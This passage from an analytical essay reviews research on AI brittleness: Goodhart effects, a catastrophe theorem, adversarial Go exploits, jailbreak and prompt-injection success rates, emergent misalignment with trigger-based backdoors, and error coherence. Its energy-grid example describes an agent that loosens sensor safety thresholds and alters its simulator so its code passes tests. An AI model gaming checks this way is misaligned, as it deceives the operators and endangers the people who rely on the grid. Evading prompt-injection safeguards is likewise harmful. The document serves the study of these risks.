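El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether over-optimising a proxy is useless or harmful depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the results, optimisation remains useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Ordinary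 testing turns up few extreme errors, so it is a poor way to find out which case applies.

### A theorem about very capable optimisers

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable system will tend to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed consequentialist objective, meaning one that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

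Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best expected performance of a system with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is the best expected result, judged by the designer's wishes, of fully optimising an objective unrelated to them. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random scoring of camera images might turn the world into something unrecognisable. They assume that the primordial value is far lower, and they call performance catastrophic when it falls below a chosen threshold between the two. Such a catastrophe is worse than having a useless machine, but it need not involve millions of deaths.

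The theorem concerns a system that knows exactly how its actions affect the world and chooses whatever maximises its proxy. To keep performance at or above a threshold *T*, the proxy must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about the designer's true preferences. Here *p* is the chance that a capable system could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taking the most attainable outcome and averaging over possible worlds. *D* measures the gap between *T* and a level *q* slightly above the primordial value:

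*D* = *T* log₂(*T*/*q*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *q*))

The factor 1/*p* appears because any one safe outcome the proxy identifies may be out of reach. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the proxy has to identify about a million safe outcomes for one of them, on average, to be attainable.

With *T* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is much less data than developers use to train a large language model. Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger requirement, of millions or billions of terabytes, because they suppose that it takes terabytes to specify a single safe outcome. In their model, this means that safe outcomes are an inconceivably small share of all possible outcomes. Nobody has measured that share or *p*.

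The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about another that is almost identical. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes are divided into groups and all outcomes in a group have the same value. In this version, *p* is the chance of reaching some outcome in a given group. They argue that *p* would still be tiny, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. That is plausible for narrow groups, but a capable system could nearly always reach some member of a group as broad as "every future in which the lights stay on". With *p* close to 1, the requirement in the example drops to about 2.3 bits. The theorem is therefore alarming only if a system can't generalise broadly about what people want.

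### Failures of competence and lapses of ability

Under the conditions of the theorem, random or simple behaviour is safe. Marklund and colleagues conclude that "Catastrophic risk arises due to extraordinary competence rather than incompetence." Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. If the agent does nothing, people continue to run the grid as before. If it acts at random, it will struggle to get even one change accepted. But a very capable agent could discover that most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. It could then loosen the thresholds to reduce outages and alter the simulator so that its code still passes. This would improve its score but increase the danger of a catastrophic blackout. A developer could forbid this trick,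 but could not list every such trick in advance.

A brittle agent could cause the same blackout in a different way. Suppose it has made thousands of good changes, so the operators approve its work with little checking. A supplier then switches a sensor from megawatts to kilowatts, and the agent misreads the numbers and sets a threshold a thousand times too high. The resulting blackout counts as an outage, so the mistake doesn't serve the agent's objective. Brittle failures like this usually score badly on both the proxy and what people want, while competent failures score well on the proxy. A more capable agent would probably notice the change of units, but a more capable optimiser would find better ways to reduce the outage count.

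The brittle agent also shows a gap in the claim that incompetence is safe. Random changes do no harm because nobody accepts them, but operators trust the brittle agent because of its earlier success. Random behaviour can also be harmful in some settings. For example, random commands to an aircraft in flight would probably crash it. Marklund and colleagues assume, without proving it, that uninformed behaviour is harmless. This assumption fails when a system already controls something dangerous, as in premise 3 of the brittleness argument.

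The remedies differ too. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any limit on how much information a proxy contains about the designer's preferences, however low, some proxy within that limit beats the contemporary value if the system optimises it gently enough. They call this Goldilocks' law, and their proof assumes that some of the best uninformed behaviours turn out better than others. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself or by stopping training early. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly revising the objective can also guarantee improvement, provided the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't obstruct the revisions. Neither remedy would help much with the misread sensor, and making that agent less capable would probably make such errors more common.

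### Whether this applies to current models

Today's language models do not maximise a fixed, written objective. Developers typically freeze a model's weights after training and then release it. Marklund and colleagues concede that such a system isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective when people use it, although it might behave as if it were. They leave the question of when frozen systems are safe to future work.

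The pressure towards extremes comes during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that developers score a model's answers with a proxy built from human ratings, AI ratings or automatic checks. Early in training, a high score usually means a good answer. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual answers, of which the scorer has seen few examples, and superficial features begin to dominate the score. The scorer is often a neural network, so it can be brittle too. Training then works much like an attacker searching for inputs that fool the scorer, except that nobody intends any harm. The scorer's brittleness can therefore cause a competent failure in the model, which becomes skilled at earning high scores for bad answers.

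Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They optimised answers against a proxy scorer and judged them with a separate "gold" scorer that stood in for human preferences. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed a curve of the same form as the drug example, *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures the distance from the original model's behaviour.

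The evidence on whether the problem grows with ability is mixed. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a 2022 finding by Alexander Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger language models did not over-optimise more than smaller ones. They cautioned against extrapolating from their results, because their models were too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, as future models might.

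The objection limits the argument's reach without refuting it. Training against a proxy can leave a model with bad habits, such as padding its answers, and experiments can test whether its errors are consistent or random. But a model with bad habits is very different from one that searches the whole range of possible outcomes for the highest score. Marklund and colleagues themselves observe that most known examples of reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its objective, are benign. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that research on badly specified objectives can establish particular kinds of failure, but not a probability of extinction. The argument applies more directly to systems that pursue a written score when deployed, such as rankings that optimise engagement, and it would apply to future agents that plan to maximise one over long periods.

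## Experiments with small changes to inputs and training

Theory can't settle premise 2, so researchers also test trained systems directly. Most of these experiments use adversarial inputs, because a deliberate search is the quickest way to find a weakness. A few use ordinary changes not designed to cause errors, and others change the training data.

### Image classifiers

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that faint, deliberate alterations to a photograph could make a neural network mislabel it. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich tested the effect of ordinary damage. They applied 15 kinds, such as blur, fog, snow and heavy compression, to a standard collection of test photographs, each at five levels of severity. Networks that labelled the clean photographs well made many more mistakes on the damaged ones. Newer networks did better than older ones on damaged images,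 but mainly because they did better on all images. The damage still added about as many errors as before. This result is more relevant to accidents than Szegedy's, since fog and blur occur without an attacker.

Progress against deliberate attacks has been slow. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's summary that his field wrote "over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". The paper also cites a 2024 image classifier whose results suggest this is a little harsh. It labelled 83.9 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, and 71 per cent when attackers could change each pixel by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255, more than 10 points better than earlier work. Even so, changes that people would barely notice made it mislabel about 15 per cent of the images it would otherwise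 have got right. It had about a billion parameters, well short of Bubeck and Sellke's guess at what a robust model would need.

### An opponent that beats a superhuman Go program

Image classifiers may be brittle only because they are not yet good enough. The board game Go is a cleaner test of this idea, because the best programs play far better than any person. Because Go is a contest, these programs have also faced opponents who try to exploit their mistakes while learning the game. Two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely.

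In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and it plays better the more positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move.

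Researchers trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its losses. When searching ahead, the adversary ran KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could not read the network's weights, and during games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. A random player would lose every game against KataGo at full strength, so the adversary first played an early, weak version. As it started to win, it moved on to stronger versions and to opponents that searched longer.

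The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, at roughly the level of a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the adversary was ahead on points under the rules KataGo was trained on. Human players would normally agree that the adversary's scattered stones were as good as captured, so the win looks like a technicality. When Wang and colleagues forbade KataGo to pass unless passing could not change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

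They trained another adversary against the patched KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. It induced KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring, although a person would have seen the danger, and the adversary captured all of it. Searching further ahead helped KataGo only a little:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
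|---|---|---|
| No search (patched version) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 (patched version) | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million positions, a single move takes over an hour on an expensive home computer.

Training this adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing that went into KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs because it learned very little beyond how to exploit one specific weakness.

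This closely fits the definition of a sharp failure. For most of a losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring. An operator who relied on that estimate would have had no useful warning. KataGo had the right objective, winning the game, and still lost, so this was a failure of competence, like the misread sensor in the energy-grid example.

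One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to replicate.

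Other Go programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than its opponent's. People who understood the strategy used it to beat both programs and at least two more. Different teams had built these programs, so this was a common-cause failure without shared weights. Someone who used Leela Zero to check KataGo's moves could have missed an error because both programs misjudged the same position.

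### Three attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which an opponent was already carrying out the ring strategy. This is a form of adversarial training, training a system on inputs that attackers have used against it. It worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against one of the updated versions. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further. Still using a ring, slightly changed, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against that version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

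Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Best new adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
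| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Training from ring positions protected KataGo against those rings, but not against larger ones of a different shape. Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. One adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It did so by inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo needed to capture a stone in return, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier position blocked the capture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received an input marking the moves the rule made illegal. The strategy worked less well when KataGo searched further.

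For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against each adversary it trained on, yet it remained vulnerable to the next one. The researchers then trained another adversary, which had not taken part in the rounds, with less than 5 per cent of the computing that the defended KataGo had used. This adversary won 81 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. The undefended KataGo had lost 97 per cent of games to its own adversary at 4,096 positions per move, so the training did make the program considerably harder to beat.

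The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that compares distant parts of the board directly. It learned only from its own games and reached the level of top human players, but it had the same weakness. The original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 positions per move, and a version with further training won 78 per cent at 65,536.

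Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the odd positions that a different kind of opponent would create. This would fit the earlier point about cases missing from the training data. It doesn't fully explain why a program trained on thousands of ring positions failed to learn a general lesson that novices pick up from a short explanation.

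These experiments are the best evidence for premise 2, because they show that a system with skill far above the human level can still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. But they do not show that the problem is permanent. KataGo was easy to defend against any fixed strategy, the defences made new ones harder to find, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might work. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

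### What a searching opponent can show

The adversary won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, but it was trained specifically to beat KataGo, so this figure does not measure how often KataGo fails in ordinary play. KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse their games, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before them. The failure must therefore have been rare in ordinary play, or at least rare enough that nobody understood it.

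A search like this proves that a failure exists and gives an upper limit on the effort needed to find it, but it doesn't measure how often the failure happens by chance. The geometric results showed that errors can be rare even when they are easy to find.

Random testing measures how often a system fails, but not very precisely when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* of about 3/*n*. So after 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. To confirm a rate below one in a billion with the same confidence, a tester would need about 3 billion trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the system.

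Adversarial experiments are still relevant to accidents, because a search for weaknesses doesn't require malice. Reward hacking shows this. An automated trading program, for example, could in principle learn to exploit a flaw in a rival program without anyone planning it.

### Whether larger language models are more robust

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger language models are more robust. They used two families of models, the larger of which ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. An attacking program searched for short additions to the text that would reverse a correct answer. The researchers counted only cases the model had got right before the attack, so that they would not mistake ordinary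 errors for a lack of robustness.

The effect of model size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On the task of picking the longer of two words, size made no difference.

Adversarial training worked much more reliably. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks fell from above 90 per cent to below 20, and further rounds brought it below 5. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing to reach a given level of robustness. They also coped better when the attacking text appeared in a slightly different place than in training. But when it appeared at the start instead of the end, the training failed to reliably protect models of any size. The models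 had apparently learned something about the attacks they had seen, but not how to ignore irrelevant text in general.

Howe and colleagues then compared the compute needed for attack and defence. For every model they studied, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. For a model of fixed size, the attacker's relative position therefore improves as both sides use more compute. With larger models, however, the defender started from a better position, so if that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model may eventually take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation from models much smaller than today's leading ones.

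### Whether longer reasoning helps

Zaremba and colleagues tested another way to use computing power, letting a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps before it answers. They gave two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, tasks such as arithmetic, together with text meant to make them give a particular wrong answer. Neither model had been specially trained to resist these attacks.

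In most cases, more reasoning made the attack less likely to succeed, and with enough reasoning the success rate approached zero. The same happened in most tests where a model read a web page containing hostile instructions. In a few cases, a model with very little time to reason was safer than one with slightly more, because it couldn't carry out the attacker's more complicated request.

Extra reasoning helped less against human testers. Forty testers tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules while it was set to one of five levels of reasoning. They needed 11 attempts on average at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the testers reused attacks that had worked at one level, the attacks succeeded 36 per cent of the time against the lowest level and 19 per cent against the highest.

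Longer reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but it didn't help when the rule was unclear. When requests asked for information with both harmless and harmful uses, attackers kept succeeding at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mostly to a mismatch between the rules the model followed and the standard they used to grade it.

Later work narrowed the finding. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller, openly available models. But when attackers could see the intermediate steps as well as the answer, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, presumably because each extra step is another place for something to go wrong. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, and that it helps more when the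 components of an attack resemble the training data. If so, longer reasoning may help least with the unfamiliar inputs that the brittleness argument is about.

### Published defences under stronger tests

Many researchers have proposed safeguards for language models and reported that almost no attacks get through. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of these safeguards in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its developer's rules, and others to stop prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads for a user. Most of the original tests had used fixed lists of known attacks, or automatic searches not adapted to the safeguard. Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker adapt to each safeguard and gave it plenty of computing power.

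Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences tested, although the attack success rates originally reported for the majority of the 12 were near zero. For two defences against prompt injection, the rate rose from as low as 1 per cent with fixed attacks to above 95 per cent with adaptive ones. In a competition with over 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had all failed.

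The same thing happened in Go, where KataGo learned to beat every adversary it had met and then lost to the next. However, Nasr and colleagues tested each defence separately, while developers usually combine several. They also tested whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take, so a defence that failed might still stop a less determined attacker. Even so, a low attack success rate is weak evidence of robustness unless the attackers were free to adapt.

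### Prompt-injection rates in 2026

Developers now publish robustness figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Prompt injection gets particular attention because agents read web pages, emails and files that strangers have written. Gray Swan, a security company, runs a test that several developers' models have taken. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

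| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, so success rates against models from the same period differ by a factor of ten. Sol was hardly more robust than its predecessor. Greater general ability therefore does not automatically make a model more resistant.

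Attackers succeed much more often when they can make repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan test, attackers broke through Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of single attempts, 33.6 per cent of series of 10 and 63 per cent of series of 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance, about 99 per cent of the series of 100 would have succeeded. The lower figure implies that the model was much weaker in some situations than in others, so an average across situations understates how easy it is to fool in the weak ones.

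The setting can matter even more than the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without additional safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. Someone who tested the model only on code might have concluded that it was immune.

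Attack success rates also depend on how hard the testers try. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that its own automated attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 in a web browser 8.0 per cent of the time, or 1.4 per cent with improved safeguards. Half a year later, it reported a rate of 31.5 per cent for a browser agent without safeguards in its card for the newer Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat. The rate probably rose because the test was much harder, not because the newer model was four times as easy to fool, since attacks in the later test succeeded 50.7 per cent of the time against Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model. With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5 per cent, and to zero when the model also answered without extended reasoning. The last difference is small, but it runs against the finding that longer reasoning helps.

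No prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in the browser across 129 test scenarios, a result The Decoder reported under the title *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of what the agent will meet, by the formula for random testing the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3 per cent. The result also depends on the attackers that the testers used. It is still a large improvement over the rates of a few months before.

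OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement. In internal tests of instructions hidden in outside material, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23 per cent of attacks and Astra resisted 99.79 per cent, which cut the failure rate to about one-eighteenth of what it had been. Astra also resisted 99.99 per cent of users' direct attempts to override higher-priority instructions.

One reason for caution is that the attacks in this test came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. Howe and colleagues' results suggest that such training protects best against attacks like those in the training data. OpenAI's jailbreak tests partly address this concern. Half the attacks in one set came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, and Astra also improved against adaptive attackers very different from those it had trained on. A few days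 after publication, OpenAI added a warning to the card's section on the model's aims that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and this applies to the robustness figures too.

Different tests can rank the same models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's test of hidden instructions, 3.77 per cent of attacks succeeded against Sol, compared with 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna, both less capable models. In Gray Swan's test, Sol was the most robust of the three. TechRepublic notes that these percentages are shares of attempted attacks in a test environment, not the chance of a security breach in actual use. That chance also depends on how many attacks an agent encounters and what it has permission to do.

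The 2026 figures weaken the claim that deliberate attacks will always be easy, but they cover only planted attacks. None of these tests measures how often an agent mistakes harmless text for an instruction, as it could when a web page includes instructions for its human readers to delete an old file.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

A small change in training can also cause a large change in behaviour. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The 6,000 examples in this experiment were requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. About 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers to a selected set of questions on other subjects were hostile to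 people or dangerous to follow. Some said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

The researchers also tested whether flawed code alone was enough to change the model's behaviour on other subjects. In one version, the requests said the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The answers were just as flawed, but the model's behaviour on other subjects did not change in the same way. The model seems to have learned something from what the examples implied about the intentions behind the answers. In another version, the model gave hostile answers only when a certain marker appeared in the question, so a developer who tested it without the marker would have found nothing wrong.

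Other researchers soon reproduced the effect. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found it in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports, including models as small as half a billion parameters. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Researchers at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the change. That is reassuring for a developer who has noticed the problem, but it also confirms that a little training can shift a model's general behaviour in either direction.

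In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. They varied the fine-tuning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without changing its behavior on other tasks, and found no convincing case. They also measured how fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity. The shifts on the training examples and on unrelated questions overlapped considerably, which may be why training on one subject affects behavior on others.

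This failure is sharp in that a narrow change to the training data changed the model's behaviour broadly, without an attacker searching for the worst input. But the researchers chose their examples deliberately, and every example in the main set was bad. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records might accidentally include some flawed examples among many good ones, and we can't tell from experiments with uniformly bad data how often that would cause trouble.

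Emergent misalignment is also an awkward example of brittleness as a distinct risk. A small change in the training data produces a model that expresses aims nobody intended. If a model acted on such aims and caused a disaster, the harm would come from misaligned goals, so it would fail the first test for a distinct risk. Most of these experiments measured models' written answers to questions, which are weaker evidence of their aims than behaviour over a long task would be.

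The change is uneven, with some questions drawing far worse answers than others, but it is partly predictable. Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity as it read each question before fine-tuning, and used it to estimate how well aligned the answer would be afterwards. If the method works on larger models, a developer could use it to decide which questions to test first.

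## Experiments on whether failures are random or systematic

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so it can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Such a failure is random, while one that recurs on every attempt is systematic. Premise 4, that people will not catch the failure in time, depends partly on which kind is more common. Suppose an operator runs every task three times and follows the majority. If each run fails independently 1 per cent of the time, two or more runs fail only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But if every run fails on the same 1 per cent of tasks, the majority is still wrong 1 per cent of the time.

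Whether failures are random or systematic can also help show whether they come from misaligned goals. A system pursuing an unintended aim should err in a consistent direction, but a malfunction may cause errors in any direction.

### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual answers from their own average. Error incoherence is variance divided by error, so it is the share of the error that comes from variation between attempts. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100 and three models each answer twice:

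| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 102, 114 | 108 | 64 | 36 | 100 | 0.36 |
| 90, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

All three have the same error, but the first model is consistently wrong and the third is right on average. Multiple-choice answers are letters, which can't be averaged in the ordinary way, so for those questions the researchers used a similar formula based on the logarithms of probabilities.

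Hägele and colleagues compare bias to misalignment and variance to an industrial accident. The comparison is loose, because a system can malfunction consistently. The energy-grid agent that mistook kilowatts for megawatts would make the same mistake on every attempt, so its error would be nearly all bias even though it had the right aim. Low error incoherence therefore wouldn't show that a system isn't brittle.

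### The survey behind the idea

The idea goes back to a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher who later worked on the experiments. He thought many arguments about AI risk assumed, without evidence, that a more intelligent machine would also be more single-minded. He observed that people are intelligent, yet they are a "hot mess" of changing and self-defeating aims.

To test the assumption, he asked colleagues to list 60 animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single, consistent set of goals explains an entry's behaviour. Entries that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence, and this held among living creatures, among organisations and among models.

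Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and it has serious weaknesses. The raters agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. He also suggested that a clever animal's actions may look incoherent only because people can't follow its plans. In an online discussion of his post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader pointed out a selection effect. Organisations become well known partly by being intelligent or coherent, so the two traits can look negatively correlated in a list of well-known organisations even if they are unrelated in general.

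Another reader argued that the result would not be reassuring even if true. People are much less coherent than amoebas by the survey's standard, but they routinely kill amoebas by pouring bleach down a drain, often without noticing. Sohl-Dickstein had conceded a related point, that a system still becomes five times as effective if its abilities grow tenfold while the share it applies coherently halves. The amoeba argument applies especially well to brittleness because it requires only a large difference in power and some carelessness.

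### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the openly available Qwen3 models, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (a wide range of subjects), software repairs from the SWE-Bench benchmark, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each task. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose that example for its unusually high variation.

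On the multiple-choice tests, the 30 attempts consisted of three with each of ten sets of worked examples. Part of the variance therefore comes from sensitivity to the wording around a question, which is brittleness in the ordinary sense, rather than from chance.

Across all tasks and models, error incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. This is the paper's most robust finding, but harder questions also take longer. A reader commenting on the online post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) thought the result almost inevitable. The reader argued that models make more mistakes on harder tasks, and that there is no reason to expect them to pursue wrong aims more often, so the share of error due to mistakes should rise.

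The researchers had anticipated part of this objection. For each question, they split the attempts at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this. The result may still depend on the questions, however, because a long argument can make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one can. An attempt may also run long because the model has already become confused, in which case the length is a result of the confusion and not its cause.

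Another result supports this last explanation. When the researchers told the models to reason for longer, error incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself made errors inconsistent, incoherence should have risen. So an unusually long attempt looks like a useful warning sign, but the experiments don't show that shortening it would help.

Combining answers helped more. The researchers drew 320 answers from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged them in groups. Averaging *n* answers divided the variance by about *n* and left the bias unchanged. In the second row of the table above, averaging nine answers would reduce the variance from 36 to 4 and the error from 100 to 68, but averaging more answers would never bring the error below 64. Hägele and colleagues note that this remedy may be impractical for agents whose actions are irreversible. For example,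 an agent that has deleted a database can't undo the deletion by averaging it with further attempts.

### Larger models

Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest fifth, errors became less consistent with size in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, but not in the Llama 3 family. An early version of the abstract emphasised that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* calls this emphasis selective, because coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments. With Gemma 3, error incoherence fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the other.

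The post's other main objection is that a share of error does not measure the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error incoherence of almost 1, but it is hardly ever wrong. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question scores 0. Hägele and colleagues deliberately used a share to separate the type of error from its frequency. That is reasonable for describing errors, but it makes "incoherent" a misleading description of the model.

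Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more specific problem. In the ordinary multiple-choice format, error incoherence for one question is approximately

(1 − *m*) / (1 − *g*)

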